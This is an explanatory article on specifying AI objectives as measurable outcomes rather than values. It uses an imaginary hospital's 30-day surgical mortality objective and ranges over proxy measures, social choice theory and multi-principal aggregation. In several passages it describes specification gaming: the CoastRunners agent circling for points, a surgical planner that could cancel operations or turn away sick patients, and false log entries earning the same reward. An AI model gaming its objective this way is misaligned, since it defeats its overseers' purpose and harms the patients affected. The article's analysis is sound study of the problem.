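# Specifying AI objectives as observable outcomes instead of values

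## What an outcome-based objective is

An outcome-based objective specifies what an artificial intelligence (AI) system should bring about, but not how. Examples are "fewer patients die within 30 days of surgery" and "the program passes its tests." With this kind of objective, designers score only what happens. They could instead score the system's actions directly, for example by how closely its treatment plans match those of an experienced surgeon, or try to give the system the values that make patients' survival worth wanting.

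Most of the vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system tries actions, receives a numerical reward, and shifts towards the actions that bring more reward over time. Much work in the field rests on the reward hypothesis, the idea that maximising a reward signal can express any goal. In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel, Ho and Harutyunyan (2024) call it one of the dogmas that have shaped the field.

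### A hospital and three backers

A hospital might have an AI system plan its surgical care. The system would recommend which patients should have an operation, set the schedule, and assign intensive care beds. Its only objective would be to lower deaths within 30 days of surgery. A doctor might support this objective because she owes care to each patient, an insurer because early deaths tend to follow expensive complications, and a religious charity that helps fund the hospital because it holds every human life sacred. The three can agree on the objective even if they disagree about why a death matters.

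The hospital is imaginary, but its measure, 30-day surgical mortality, is widely used. *Using a National Representative Sample* (Qiu, Freundlich and colleagues, 2019) reports that the US federal government, the organisations that pay for care, and quality groups all rely on it as a sign of surgical success.

An outcome is a state of the world or a course of events that the AI's actions help to produce. For example, one patient walks out of the hospital on day 9 and another dies on day 12. An observation is information about the world from sensors, records or people, such as a discharge form marked "alive". The two usually agree, but if a patient dies at home and nobody tells the hospital, its records still list the patient as alive.

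Values are the considerations by which a person judges an outcome or action good or bad, so the doctor, the insurer and the charity judge the same outcome by different values. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes values roughly as facts about what is good or bad and about what people ought to promote. Philosophers dispute whether such facts exist. Gabriel replies that in practice an AI could align only with people's beliefs about value, and that there are good reasons to do this whether or not the facts exist.

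### The objective as a function

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, give a compact formal version. Let O be the set of possible outcomes. A policy, π, is the AI's way of behaving, the rule that fixes what it does in each situation. The environment determines how likely each outcome o is under each policy, a probability they write as ρ(o | π). A reward function then attaches a number to every outcome:

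r : O → ℝ

The best policy by this standard has the highest expected reward, which is the sum of ρ(o | π) × r(o) over all outcomes o.

In the hospital, let r equal 0 if a patient is alive on day 30 and −1 if the patient is dead. Suppose that 2% of patients die under policy A and 1.5% under policy B. The expected rewards are −0.020 and −0.015, so optimisation favours B. Now suppose that B's death rate is lower because it keeps dying patients on ventilators until day 31 against their wishes. The expected rewards stay the same, because r depends only on the outcome. Marklund and colleagues write that "the desirability of an outcome is independent of how it was generated". They call such reward functions consequentialist, a term from moral philosophy for theories that judge acts by their results.

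By contrast, they call objectives that evaluate actions directly "deontological", and their example is training a system to imitate what humans do. In the hospital, a deontological objective might reward the AI each time it orders clot-preventing treatment before an operation, regardless of what happens to the patient. Health researchers already make this distinction. Qiu and colleagues list clot prevention as a process measure and mortality as an outcome measure.

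How sharp the distinction is depends on how much an outcome includes. If O contains only "alive on day 30" and "dead by day 30", the objective leaves out the unwanted ventilation. If an outcome is the whole course of events, including what the staff did and whether the patient consented, r can give the ventilation a bad score. The formal definition permits either reading. In their examples, Marklund and colleagues treat an outcome as a long sequence of observations, such as the requests, data and test logs that a coding system receives. This lets the objective cover more of what happens, but the reward then depends on what the logs contain, so a log entry gets the same reward whether it is true or false.

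Marklund and colleagues also distinguish two reward functions. The true one expresses the designer's preferences among outcomes, but it is too complex to write down exactly. The system therefore optimises a proxy, a measurable stand-in for the intended goal. Their theorems concern what happens when a very capable system maximises that proxy. *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (LaCroix, 2026) gives the example of predictive policing. Developers want to know where crime will occur but cannot observe this, so they use arrest records instead. Arrest records track police activity better than they track crime, so the system sends more officers to districts that already have many, and the extra arrests appear to confirm the forecast.

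### From a value to a reward

Four steps connect the charity's belief in the sanctity of life to a numerical reward in a training run. This value supports a goal, the goal becomes an outcome variable, someone records the variable, and a formula calculates the reward from the record.

**Value → goal → outcome variable → recorded number → reward**

Translating a value into a goal can lose part of the value, even before anyone measures anything. The three backers translate their reasons into the goal that patients survive surgery. But according to a 2017 joint consensus statement by the American Society for Enhanced Recovery (ASER) and Perioperative Quality Initiative (POQI), short-term survival does not fully describe the outcome from the patient's perspective, because survivors of a complicated recovery risk lasting physical and psychological harm. The goal of survival therefore leaves out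 part of what a doctor who values the patient's welfare cares about.

The next link replaces "survive surgery" with "alive on day 30". Mizushima, Yamamoto and colleagues (2018), in *Validity and significance of 30‐day mortality rate as a quality indicator*, followed 148,017 cancer operations in Japan and counted deaths up to day 210. The 30-day figure captured only 38.7% of those deaths after removal of the oesophagus, and 53.3% after removal of the right side of the colon, the highest share among seven procedures. Capturing 90% took 120 to 150 days, depending on the operation. A hospital could therefore record 30-day mortality accurately and still miss about half of the deaths it is meant to represent.

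The records of an outcome may also be split between sources. *Sex Disparities After Coronary Artery Bypass Grafting and Hospital Quality* (2024), a study of heart bypass surgery in the United States, used patients' discharge status to identify deaths in hospital but needed a separate Medicare file to identify deaths elsewhere. An AI that learns only from its own hospital's records would count a patient who died at home on day 20 as a success.

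The objective also needs a formula for the reward. If the reward is −1 for each recorded death, the AI can reach the maximum by cancelling every operation. Dividing deaths by operations removes that solution, but the AI can then improve its score by turning away the sickest patients. The bypass study ranked hospitals by a risk-adjusted rate, which accounts for how ill patients were before surgery. Risk adjustment creates an incentive to exaggerate illness in the records, and Qiu and colleagues cite reports of hospitals that coded patients as sicker than they were.

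Each link can fail while the others hold, so it helps to know which one is in dispute. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, use a scheme from social science to tell these disputes apart. It runs from a broad background concept to an explicit definition, then to the instruments that measure it, and finally to the measurements. Debates about whether the definition captures what people mean are conceptual, and debates about whether the instruments measure what was defined are operational. The charity can make the conceptual argument that 30 days is too short without knowing anything about databases. Whether deaths at home reach the file is an operational question for the records office.

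Designers of reward functions follow a similar order. In *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, Shi and Knox (2026) start from a task and repeatedly ask why each aim matters until they reach "fundamental objectives". They then choose measurable outcome variables for these objectives and weight the variables to form a reward. In their driving example, "minimize collisions" is measured by peak acceleration or jerk (the rate at which acceleration changes). An emergency stop that prevents a crash also produces a high peak, so even a reasonable variable can measure its goal poorly.

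A system can behave badly even when its objective is well specified. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) separates faults in the specified criterion from faults in learning and in execution, and recommends that investigators trace each failure to its source before blaming the objective. LaCroix adds that a system with a perfectly specified objective can still go wrong if the people who rely on it cannot verify what it does, or if it serves some of them at the expense of others.

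### Other things an AI might align with

A stated outcome is only one candidate for what an AI should follow. Gabriel considers six candidates and finds each of the first five incomplete.

| Target | What the AI does | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions | What I tell it to do | Literalism: King Midas got exactly what he asked for |
| Expressed intentions | What I mean it to do | My intentions may be irrational, misinformed or harmful |
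| Revealed preferences | What my behaviour shows I prefer | Many reward functions fit the same behaviour, and people choose things that harm them |
| Ideal (or informed) preferences | What I would want if I were rational and informed | A rational, informed person can still want to harm others |
| Interests or well-being | What is objectively best for me | My interests do not settle what I owe to other people |
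| Values | What it morally ought to do, as an individual or society defines it | Someone must decide which values, and whose |

Gabriel favours the last, in the form of principles that people with different moral beliefs could each endorse. Value learning, a family of methods in which an AI infers what people want from their choices, corrections or statements, fits most naturally under revealed preferences.

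The list omits outcomes because its six targets concern where an AI's aim comes from, whereas an outcome is something the aim can be about. The AI receives the hospital's objective as an instruction, so the Midas problem applies here too. The objective's content comes from interests. Gabriel counts physical health and security among the goods that most people accept as part of well-being, which helps explain why three such different backers could agree on the objective.

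Rights fit outcome-based objectives least well. Gabriel describes rights as claims that are hard to aggregate and that forbid anyone from doing certain things to a person. He suspects that a system built to maximise reward will align more easily with theories that maximise some good than with theories based on rights.

Objectives specified as values still need the chain. In *How to specify an alignment target*, Juggins (2025) argues that "human values" is too vague to be a target by itself, since hardly anyone opposes fairness or goodness and people mean different things by them. Someone still has to turn the idea into a detailed specification, and the specification into a form that training can use.

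### Two attractions and two worries

The hospital's backers agree on an objective without agreeing on their reasons, which political philosophers call overlapping consensus. There is some evidence that this works for AI. In *Chain of Alignment*, Konya, Ovadya and colleagues (2024) asked about 600 people in the United States to help set objectives for how a language model should handle mental-health questions, and experts wrote the rules for meeting them. Public support for the resulting sets of objectives ranged from 96% to 98%, compared with 76% for a policy on model behaviour from an earlier, similar process. The researchers explain the difference by saying that people who want the same result often disagree about what will achieve it. However, the two exercises were separate, and the objectives listed values as well as good and bad outcomes, so the gap does not measure the effect of outcomes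 alone.

Outcomes are also easier to check than motives. Anyone with the right records can establish whether a patient was alive on day 30, without knowing beforehand which treatment plan would achieve that. Marklund and colleagues similarly point out that a designer could reward a system for curing cancer without knowing how to cure it. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (2022) recommends feedback on outcomes only where there is a reliable and complete way to evaluate them, and feedback on the steps of the work where there isn't.

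However, an objective stated as an outcome may leave out the reasons for wanting that outcome. Suppose that a patient on day 25 refuses further treatment. The doctor can consider whether her reasons for wanting fewer deaths apply here, but the AI has only the count of deaths, which would be lower if treatment continued for five more days.

The other worry is gaming, or scoring well in a way that defeats the purpose. Gabriel describes an AI system, trained to maximise its score in the boat-racing game CoastRunners, that circled endlessly and collected points without finishing the race. People game measures too. Qiu and colleagues report that after New York State published the mortality figures of individual heart surgeons, some high-risk patients could not get an operation. They also looked for gaming of 30-day mortality in 1,725,291 surgical admissions to 158 US hospitals in 2010 and 2011.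 If hospitals were prolonging life support to get patients past day 30, deaths should have jumped just afterwards, but they did not rise significantly at any of the hospitals. The data covered only deaths in hospital, and the test could detect only this form of gaming.

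## How people with different reasons can agree on an outcome

The hospital's doctor, insurer and charity can all support fewer deaths within 30 days because they don't have to agree on why a death matters. In 1995 the American legal scholar Cass Sunstein called this kind of arrangement an incompletely theorised agreement. He had in mind judges, who have to decide a case even if they hold incompatible views about justice. Caputo's *Alignment as Jurisprudence* (2025), which applies legal theory to AI, quotes Sunstein's description of judges who agree on the result and on a narrow explanation for it but "need not agree on fundamental principle".

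People also agree on outcomes for different reasons outside courts. Some support laws that protect endangered species because they think humans owe something to nature, others because ecosystems depend on the species, and others because an obscure plant might yield a medicine. Leaving the reasons out of a ruling saves time. Sunstein also saw a moral advantage in it, because a judge who rules on narrow grounds doesn't tell the losing litigant that her deepest convictions are false.

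### Agreement in bioethics and human rights

The philosopher Stephen Toulmin saw this kind of agreement in the 1970s, when he worked with the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects. Its eleven members, who had different professional and religious backgrounds, had to recommend rules for medical research on groups such as children and prisoners. In *The Tyranny of Principles* (1981), Toulmin reported that the commissioners mostly agreed when they discussed particular kinds of cases but appealed to different principles when they explained their judgements. He concluded that they were surer of the judgements than of the principles meant to support them. This is one insider's account of one commission whose members were under pressure to produce recommendations, so it shows that such agreement can happen but not how often it does.

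Jacques Maritain, a French Catholic philosopher, told a similar story about the preparations for the 1948 Universal Declaration of Human Rights. At a UNESCO meeting in France, someone was astonished that champions of opposed ideologies had agreed on a list of rights. They replied that they agreed as long as nobody asked them why.

The philosopher Charles Taylor later considered what a worldwide consensus on human rights would need. He separated norms of conduct from the legal forms that enforce them and from the beliefs that justify them. One society might forbid torture because individuals have a right against it, and another because Buddhism teaches non-violence. Taylor thought agreement on the norms was enough to start with. But he argued that the parties should then learn how the others see the matter, because people who neither understand nor respect each other's reasons will struggle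 to settle later disputes.

The hospital's agreement resembles John Rawls's overlapping consensus, though Rawls was concerned with more abstract matters. He wanted citizens with different religions and philosophies to agree on principles of justice for their main institutions, each for reasons drawn from their own beliefs. He distinguished this from a *modus vivendi*, a truce that each side keeps only while it serves that side's interests. The doctor and the charity have moral reasons to want patients to survive, and these would hold even if the cost of care changed. The insurer's reason is financial, so its support is closer to a *modus vivendi*. If survivors became more expensive than patients who die early, the insurer would have a reason to leave the agreement.

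### Results, principles and objectives

When people disagree deeply, Rawls recommends looking for more abstract principles that they can share, while Sunstein recommends looking for agreement on the particular case. Sunstein also warns that people can agree on an abstraction and still disagree about almost everything it requires. People drafting a constitution, for example, may all vote for "equality" while disagreeing about what the government must do about it.

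Most proposals for agreement about AI have followed Rawls. Gabriel suggests human rights as principles that people with different beliefs could share. He finds a trade-off between support and guidance. Protection from violence has wide support but gives an AI little guidance about which goals to pursue. A right to health care would give more guidance, but fewer people accept it. Gabriel also cites a review of 84 codes of AI ethics, which found that the codes converge on words such as "transparency" and "fairness" but not on what the words mean or how to apply them.

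Some AI researchers worry mainly about present harms such as biased decisions and fraud, while others worry about future systems that could threaten human survival. Both groups can support a rule that laboratories test a model for misuse before releasing it, without settling which danger matters more. They do have to write the rule down, because agreeing only that "developers should act responsibly" avoids the argument without producing a policy.

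An outcome-based objective falls between a verdict and a principle. "Fewer deaths within 30 days" is almost as concrete as a verdict, but like a principle it applies to every patient the hospital will treat, including those in circumstances none of the three backers imagined. Judges who agree on a result without agreeing on a theory can leave the next hard case to a court, but a hospital that trains an AI system on an agreed objective has already decided how the next case will be scored.

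### Building rules from agreed cases

Caputo discusses case-based reasoning, a method closer to Sunstein's. Its developers start with a few example cases and a feature that experts think is important, such as the user's age when deciding whether an internet service should have special protections. A language model writes versions of the case that differ only in the user's age, and people decide what should happen in each. Another model then trains on the cases and decisions and applies the pattern to new cases.

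If people decide cases differently when the user is an adult instead of a minor, the model can infer that minors should get more protection. Some participants might have been thinking of children's vulnerability and others of parents' authority, but they agree on the outcome in each case. Caputo treats the resulting rule as an incompletely theorised agreement.

The weak point in the example is the experts' choice to vary age. Any two cases have endless similarities and differences. Sunstein accepted that "one needs a theory of relevant similarities and differences", and that analogy alone cannot provide one. The experts supplied that theory when they chose age. If they had varied the user's income or country instead, the same starting case could have produced a different rule.

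Sunstein replies that general principles constrain people even less. His example is *Buck v. Bell* (1927), in which the US Supreme Court upheld forced sterilisation. Sunstein thinks Justice Holmes reasoned from a very general idea of public welfare and failed to test it against the narrower principles behind earlier cases. The example is a fair warning about abstract principles, but it doesn't establish which similarities between cases count. Caputo points out that Sunstein, in later writing about AI, said that a person reasoning by analogy must ask which principle is "actually better". Asking that comes close to the theorising that the agreement was meant to avoid.

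Caputo's own proposal gives the public a larger role. Participants would choose principles, a language model would write borderline cases for each one, and supporters of different principles would judge the same cases. Where they agreed on an answer, developers could use it as a fixed point for training. The public would also debate which similarities between cases should matter. This would reduce the experts' influence, but the proposal is untested, and Caputo concedes that nobody could write enough cases to cover every situation a model might encounter.

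### A new case brings the reasons back

The backers agree that fewer patients should die, but they can't decide from that alone what to do about the patient who refuses further treatment on day 25. To decide, they have to consult the reasons they left out.

They might try to settle the matter by voting. Suppose all three agree that the AI should plan to withdraw treatment if, and only if, the refusal is valid and a valid refusal outweighs the patient's chance of survival. A refusal is valid if the patient understands the consequences and nobody has put pressure on them. The doctor thinks the refusal is valid and outweighs the chance of survival. The insurer doubts that a heavily medicated patient can give a valid refusal, but would respect one. The charity accepts that the refusal is valid but puts the patient's survival first.

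| | Is the refusal valid? | Does a valid refusal outweigh survival? | Withdraw treatment? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Insurer | No | Yes | No |
| Charity | Yes | No | No |
| **Majority** | **Yes** | **Yes** | **No** |

Although each voter is consistent, majorities accept every condition and reject the conclusion that follows from them. Philosophers call this the discursive dilemma. In 2002 Christian List and Philip Pettit proved that no voting rule can always give a complete and consistent set of answers if it accepts every consistent combination of opinions, treats all voters alike, and decides every question in the same way from the votes on that question alone.

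The same three people cast both sets of votes, but the AI system's behaviour depends on which set the hospital uses to train it. The system continues treatment if the hospital trains it on the votes in the last column, and stops treatment if the hospital trains it on the votes about the two conditions.

Now suppose that another patient signed a refusal before the operation, with a lawyer present and no medication. The insurer accepts that this refusal is valid and votes to withdraw treatment, so the majority changes sides. A system that knew only the earlier verdict, "continue", could not have predicted this. It would have needed to know why the insurer voted as it did. (The insurer's doubt was partly about the facts of the patient's condition, and disagreements about facts cause further trouble for shared objectives.)

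The backers did not need to agree on their reasons first. If each of the three rejects the other two's reasons, every reason for wanting fewer deaths loses by two votes to one, so a procedure that required a majority for the reason would reject an objective that all three support. The hospital could instead record each backer's reasons without asking the others to endorse them. When those reasons conflict in a new case, as they do for the patient on day 25, the system could refer the case to people.

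### What people agree about in studies

Sunstein's view implies that people agree more easily about results than about values. Klingefjord, Lowe and Edelman (2024), in *What are human values, and how do we align AI to them?*, claim that people can also converge on values if researchers elicit them well. They define values as what a person pays attention to when choosing and cares about for its own sake. By this definition, "pro-life" is a slogan, and the value behind it might be helping someone find people with more life experience to advise her.

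The study had 500 participants, representative of the United States by age, sex and political affiliation. Each chose one of three requests to a chatbot: a Christian girl asking for advice about an abortion, a parent asking how to make a ten-year-old do his homework, or a user asking about the weapons carried by the rioters of January 6, 2021. The language model GPT-4 interviewed participants about what the chatbot should consider in its answer, and summarised each person's value on a card.

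GPT-4 also wrote short stories in which a fictional person moved from one value to another, and participants said whether the person had become wiser. When a majority said yes, the researchers added a link between the two values for that type of situation. The result, which they call a moral graph, contained 85 values and 100 links.

Almost all participants (97%) arrived at a card, including people who began with statements such as "Abortion is murder". Participants then saw their own value beside one that others had judged wiser and one that others had judged less wise, and 89% said their value had ended up in a fair position. The graph had only one small loop, where following the links to wiser values leads back to the start. Many loops would have suggested that participants had no common view of which values were wiser.

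These numbers show that people accepted the process, not that they agreed about what the chatbot should do. The study did not measure whether participants would approve of a chatbot trained on the graph. The researchers left out conflicts they could not resolve, which happened about 4% of the time. GPT-4 wrote the stories so that each change of value would look like a gain in wisdom, which may have encouraged participants to say yes. All participants were American.

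The study is also weaker evidence against Sunstein's view than it seems. The values on the cards are specific advice for specific conversations, so they are more like his narrow explanations than like "freedom" or "tradition". The participants may have converged because the researchers asked them about something concrete.

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) tested agreement on results more directly. It surveyed about 1,000 people who could read English in 19 countries, about a third of them in the United States. Each participant ranked four possible responses to each of 5 to 20 requests on sensitive subjects. OpenAI then had its model GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses using the Model Spec, a public document that describes how the company wants its models to behave.

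On average, participants agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. Agreement was high where the Spec deals with honesty, fairness and objectivity. Most disagreements were about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

The 80% figure compares people's judgments with a model's interpretation of the Spec, so it doesn't measure how much people agreed with one another. The model had learned from data on human preferences, so it might have matched the participants without much help from the Spec. Participants also judged each response separately, without weighing wider effects. Someone might prefer a chatbot that writes persuasive political messages on request, yet object if it did so for millions of people.

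OpenAI also collected the same participants' reasons, which Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues (2026) published in *CoVal*. For each request, participants rated six criteria for a good response on a scale from −10 to 10, and could add their own. The cleaned data cover 986 requests and about 15,000 criteria, some of which directly contradict each other.

In one request to a chatbot, a manager who thought women too emotional to lead wanted to avoid hiring them without being sued. The positively rated criteria for the response included both stating a clear moral objection and keeping a neutral, non-judgemental tone. Hitzig and colleagues then made a shorter list of highly rated criteria that were compatible with each other. They left out both of these criteria but kept a warning about the legal penalties for discrimination. People can accept that warning whether or not they want the chatbot to condemn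 the manager.

A follow-up study with 982 people tested whether the criteria predicted preferences between new responses to 140 of the requests. People preferred the response that scored higher on the criteria in a little over 60% of individual comparisons, where chance would give 50%. The full and shortened lists predicted preferences about equally well. They also ranked pairs of responses in the same order about 90% of the time, so removing the conflicting reasons usually did not change which response scored higher.

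This is an encouraging sign that people can agree without sharing reasons, but the test was easy. Participants compared the response that the original group had liked best with two rewritten versions of it. Conflicting reasons are less likely to matter in a choice between versions of a popular answer than in a case like the patient's refusal.

### The objection to expecting convergence

In *Societal and technological progress as sewing an ever-growing, ever-changing, patchy, and polychrome*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) doubt that better methods would bring people's values together. They think much work on AI alignment relies on an "Axiom of Rational Convergence", the assumption that rational people with enough time and information, and without bias or coercion, would eventually settle on one set of values. They argue that many disagreements persist despite education, information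 and reflection because people have different interests and ways of life.

Leibo and colleagues argue that societies stay together through courts, legislatures, negotiation and habits of compromise. People obey rules they dislike because they consider the procedure fair, because the state compels them, or because they benefit from the system as a whole. The researchers want AI systems to work similarly, following norms that suit the setting and that different communities can help shape.

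Someone who wants to align AI with human values can also reject the axiom. Eliezer Yudkowsky's 2004 proposal, coherent extrapolated volition, would have an AI act on what people would want if they knew more and thought faster, but only where those wishes cohere. Leibo and colleagues still distrust such idealised wishes. They argue that even minimal ethical principles contain assumptions from their designers' culture, and that people inside a culture cannot easily tell which of their rules others would share.

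This objection also applies to agreements on outcomes, even though they don't require shared values. Leibo and colleagues want groups to cooperate on practical goals despite their divisions, but they apply their argument even to a goal that sounds as uncontroversial as "prevent human extinction". Hardly anyone opposes the slogan, but anyone who turns it into a plan must decide what sacrifices are acceptable now, which parts of human life to preserve, and whose idea of a good future to follow. Some cultures even rank sacred values above survival.

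The hospital faces the same difficulty on a smaller scale. To turn "fewer patients should die" into a plan, someone must decide how many risky operations to refuse and how much pain an extra week of life can justify. The backers may then discover that they agreed on less than they thought. Even if they agree on the goal, they may quarrel over who pays. Leibo and colleagues describe this as a free-rider problem, in which each party gains from a shared project but would like the others to bear its cost. The insurer, for example, might welcome fewer deaths but leave the charity to buy the extra intensive care beds.

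Steingrüber and Baum (2025) warn in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment and Their Prospects* that everyone affected by an AI may agree only on a "lowest common normative denominator", which is too little to regulate the system. Developers would then have to add rules that some people reject, and risk coercing those people.

How serious this is depends partly on whether people can go elsewhere. Steingrüber and Baum imagine an AI assistant that refuses to buy meat. The refusal does not coerce a customer who can easily use another assistant or go to the shop. But a patient who arrives for emergency surgery cannot look for a hospital whose AI has a different objective. The backers' agreement therefore needs more justification than an agreement about a shopping assistant would, and the affected patients were not among the three backers who made it.

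If Leibo and colleagues are right, the backers should expect to keep negotiating. They would do better to check whether they agree on difficult cases before training starts than to rely on everyone's support for "fewer deaths". They would also need to choose who decides cases the objective doesn't settle, such as the refusal on day 25. They could accept a review panel for different reasons, just as they accepted the objective. But Steingrüber and Baum point out that procedures also rest on moral assumptions, such as that every vote should count equally, and someone affected by the AI might reasonably reject those too.

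## Joint objectives when the parties also disagree about facts

The doctor and the insurer disagree about the patient on day 25 partly because they disagree about a question of fact, whether a heavily medicated person can understand what a refusal means. *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable Nor Sufficient* (Großmann, 2026) separates the normative problem of choosing an AI's target from the epistemic problem of finding out what people want and what an action will cause. The hospital's backers face both problems but still need a single reward function. Economists have a well-known result for combining several people's aims into one, but it applies only if those people agree about the facts.

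### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi proved that, under a few assumptions, a group's objective must be a weighted sum of its members' objectives. Each member gives every outcome a number, its utility, and ranks risky options by expected utility, calculated in the same way as expected reward. The group ranks options in the same way. It also respects unanimity, so if every member is indifferent between two options, the group is too. The group's utility for an outcome o then has this form, apart from a constant:

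U(o) = w₁U₁(o) + w₂U₂(o) + … + wₙUₙ(o)

For the hospital, U would be an ordinary outcome-based reward function. The theorem does not supply the weights, so the backers would have to bargain over them. They would also have to agree on how to scale their utilities, because an insurer that multiplied all its utilities by ten would have ten times as much influence at the same weight.

The theorem also assumes that all members assign the same probabilities. In *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes*, Gilboa, Samet and Schmeidler (2004) find this restrictive because much disagreement is about what will happen. "Everyone wants peace and prosperity," they write, yet people disagree about how to get them.

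*When is it (im)possible to respect all individuals' preferences under uncertainty?* (2025) cites earlier proofs that a group with conflicting beliefs cannot both maximise expected utility and respect every unanimous preference, unless one member becomes a kind of dictator. The paper then proves a similar impossibility for a more general class of preferences. The group must therefore drop one of the requirements, and many economists think it should be the one about unanimity.

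### Agreement that rests on opposite beliefs

Gilboa and colleagues explain why with the example of a duel. Two gentlemen agree to fight, although either could back out. Each assigns a utility of 1 to winning, 0 to no duel, and −5 to losing, which is fatal. A man who puts his chance of winning at 85% expects 0.85 × 1 + 0.15 × (−5) = 0.10 from the duel, slightly more than the 0 he gets from no duel. If both men are this confident, both want to fight.

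The men's estimates of their own chances of winning add up to 170%, so at least one estimate is wrong. If p is the probability that the first man wins, he should fight only if p is above 5/6, and his opponent should fight only if p is below 1/6, so no value of p justifies fighting for both. If they fight, their utilities add up to −4 whoever wins.

Mongin (2015), in *Spurious Unanimity and the Pareto Principle*, calls this spurious unanimity: people share a preference but not the reasons for it. (The Pareto principle is the rule that a group should adopt any preference all its members share.) Mongin argues that a preference alone gives a planner no reason to act, so the planner has to look at the reasons behind it, which conflict here. Such cases are common. In the standard model of choice under uncertainty, if two people assign different probabilities and rank even one pair of outcomes in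 opposite ways, there are infinitely many bets that both would accept.

Gilboa and colleagues narrow the rule. If all members are indifferent between two options, the group must be too, but only when the members agree on the probabilities of each option's outcomes. This restores Harsanyi's weighted sum of utilities and makes the group's probabilities a weighted sum of the members' probabilities. With equal weights, the group gives each duellist a 50% chance of winning and assigns either one's death an average utility of −2, so it prefers no duel.

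*No-Betting-Pareto Dominance* (Gilboa, Samuelson and Schmeidler, 2013) later proposed testing whether any single set of beliefs could make the option attractive to everyone. The duel fails this test because no single value of p makes it attractive to both duelists. An ordinary purchase can pass because the buyer and seller may have different tastes, which, unlike beliefs, cannot be mistaken.

Spurious unanimity is a bigger threat to agreement on actions than to agreement on outcomes. A person's preference for an action depends on both what they want and what they expect the action to cause, so a mistaken expectation can hide a conflict between what the parties want. Suppose the charity and the insurer both support a second operating theatre. The charity expects it to take frail patients whom other hospitals turn away, while the insurer expects healthy patients and cheap, routine operations.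 If they discussed which patients should get surgery, they would find the conflict before the hospital paid for anything.

Mongin doubts that outcomes are so safe, because what people call a consequence usually has further uncertain consequences. A preference for it may therefore also depend on a forecast. For example, the insurer supports the hospital's objective because of a prediction about costs, which could be false.

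Mongin also argues that unanimity can be spurious even when nobody disagrees about the facts. In his example, everyone in a poor country knows that a new bridge will end the traditional way of life and make the poor more comfortable. One group wants the old ways gone and regrets the comfort, which it thinks will make the poor more demanding. Another wants the comfort and regrets the loss of tradition. Both groups support the bridge, but he thinks a planner has no reason to follow their shared preference.

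If he is right, an incompletely theorised agreement is at risk whenever the reasons behind it conflict. But different reasons need not conflict. The doctor's duty of care and the charity's belief in the sanctity of life both favour a patient's survival, and neither backer regrets what the other hopes to gain, whereas the bridge's supporters do. The backers could check for this by asking each party whether it would be sorry if the others got what they hoped to gain.

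The doctor and the charity should also check any procedure they adopt for deciding hard cases. *Robust Voting under Uncertainty* (2025) describes supporters and opponents of an amendment who all accept a two-thirds voting rule because each side believes more than two-thirds of voters agree with it. The doctor and the charity might likewise welcome a review panel because each expects to have the majority.

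Probabilities can mislead even when people agree on them. Mongin imagines an urn in which one ball in ten is white. Two people each draw a ball, put it back, and keep the result secret. An observer then asks each of them how likely it is that the total number of white balls drawn is even. A person who drew white thinks the other probably drew black, and so answers 10%. If both answer 10%, averaging their answers also gives 10%. But the observer can work out that both must have drawn white, so the total is certain to be even. *Bayesian social aggregation* (2024) notes that this kind of agreement, which comes only from different private information, also defeats the narrower unanimity rule. The backers therefore need to tell one another what they know before they combine their beliefs.

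### A policy that settles bets

In *Servant of Many Masters*, Critch and Russell (2017) study owners who want one AI to act for all of them but still disagree about the facts after telling each other their beliefs. In their example, Alice and Bob own a robot that will divide a cake. Neither cares about the cake's colour, but Alice is 90% sure it will be red and Bob is 90% sure it will be green. If the robot always splits the cake evenly, each gets 50% of it. If the robot gives the whole cake to Alice when it is red and to Bob when it is green, each expects to get 90% of it on average.

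They prefer the bet to sharing even if the second half of a cake is worth less to them than the first. Critch and Russell set the utility of half a cake at 20 and a whole one at 30. Each person then expects a utility of 0.9 × 30 = 27 from the bet, compared with 20 from sharing.

A robot that maximises a fixed weighted sum of their utilities can't follow this rule. With these numbers, whatever the colour, it gives the whole cake to one person if that person has more than twice the other's weight, and otherwise halves it.

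To see what the robot must do instead, start before anyone has seen the cake. A policy is Pareto-optimal if no other policy would give one owner more without giving the other less, where each owner judges by their own beliefs. Critch and Russell prove that every such policy maximises w₁E₁[U₁] + w₂E₂[U₂] for some weights, with each expectation calculated from that person's own probabilities. The robot can choose a different action for each observation o, so for each one it maximises

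w₁P₁(o) × E₁[U₁ | o] + w₂P₂(o) × E₂[U₂ | o]

Here P₁(o) is the probability that Alice gave to the observation in advance, and E₁[U₁ | o] is the utility she would expect after seeing it. The robot therefore multiplies each person's weight by the probability that person gave to what happened. If Alice and Bob start with equal weights and the cake is red, the ratio of their weights becomes 0.9 to 0.1, or nine to one, and Alice gets the whole cake. If their beliefs had been the same, both weights would have changed by the same factor and their ratio would have stayed the same, as with Harsanyi's fixed weights.

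Small differences in accuracy add up over many observations. Suppose the charity estimates a 70% chance each month that the hospital's death rate will fall, while the insurer estimates 40%. After ten months, the rate has fallen seven times and risen three times. The charity's weight has grown relative to the insurer's by a factor of (0.7/0.4)⁷ × (0.3/0.6)³, or about 6.3. If they began with equal weight, the AI now gives 86% of the weight to the charity's wishes and 14% to the insurer's.

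Critch and Russell argue for such a policy because it attracts people to share an AI, including colleagues, families, and rival nations that might otherwise race to build separate systems. But Alice and Bob together expect 1.8 cakes when there is only one, so the bet is attractive for the same reason as the duel. No single probability would make both of them prefer the bet to splitting the cake, so the bet fails the no-betting test.

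After the cake arrives, the loser has nothing and may want to leave the arrangement. Critch and Russell acknowledge that the gains depend on the parties keeping to the contract after their bets are settled. In a hospital, a backer's skill at forecasting death rates is also a poor reason to give its moral views more say over patients, who took no part in the bet. A fixed reward function gives up the apparent gains from betting but keeps the weights the backers agreed on.

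### Voting on the goal and betting on the means

*Futarchy*, by the economist Robin Hanson, proposes another way to reward good forecasts. Under futarchy, voters elect representatives who define a measure of national welfare, and speculators bet on which policies will raise it. A proposal becomes law when market prices clearly indicate that it would increase expected welfare. Accurate forecasters earn money, but the results of the bets don't change the definition of welfare.

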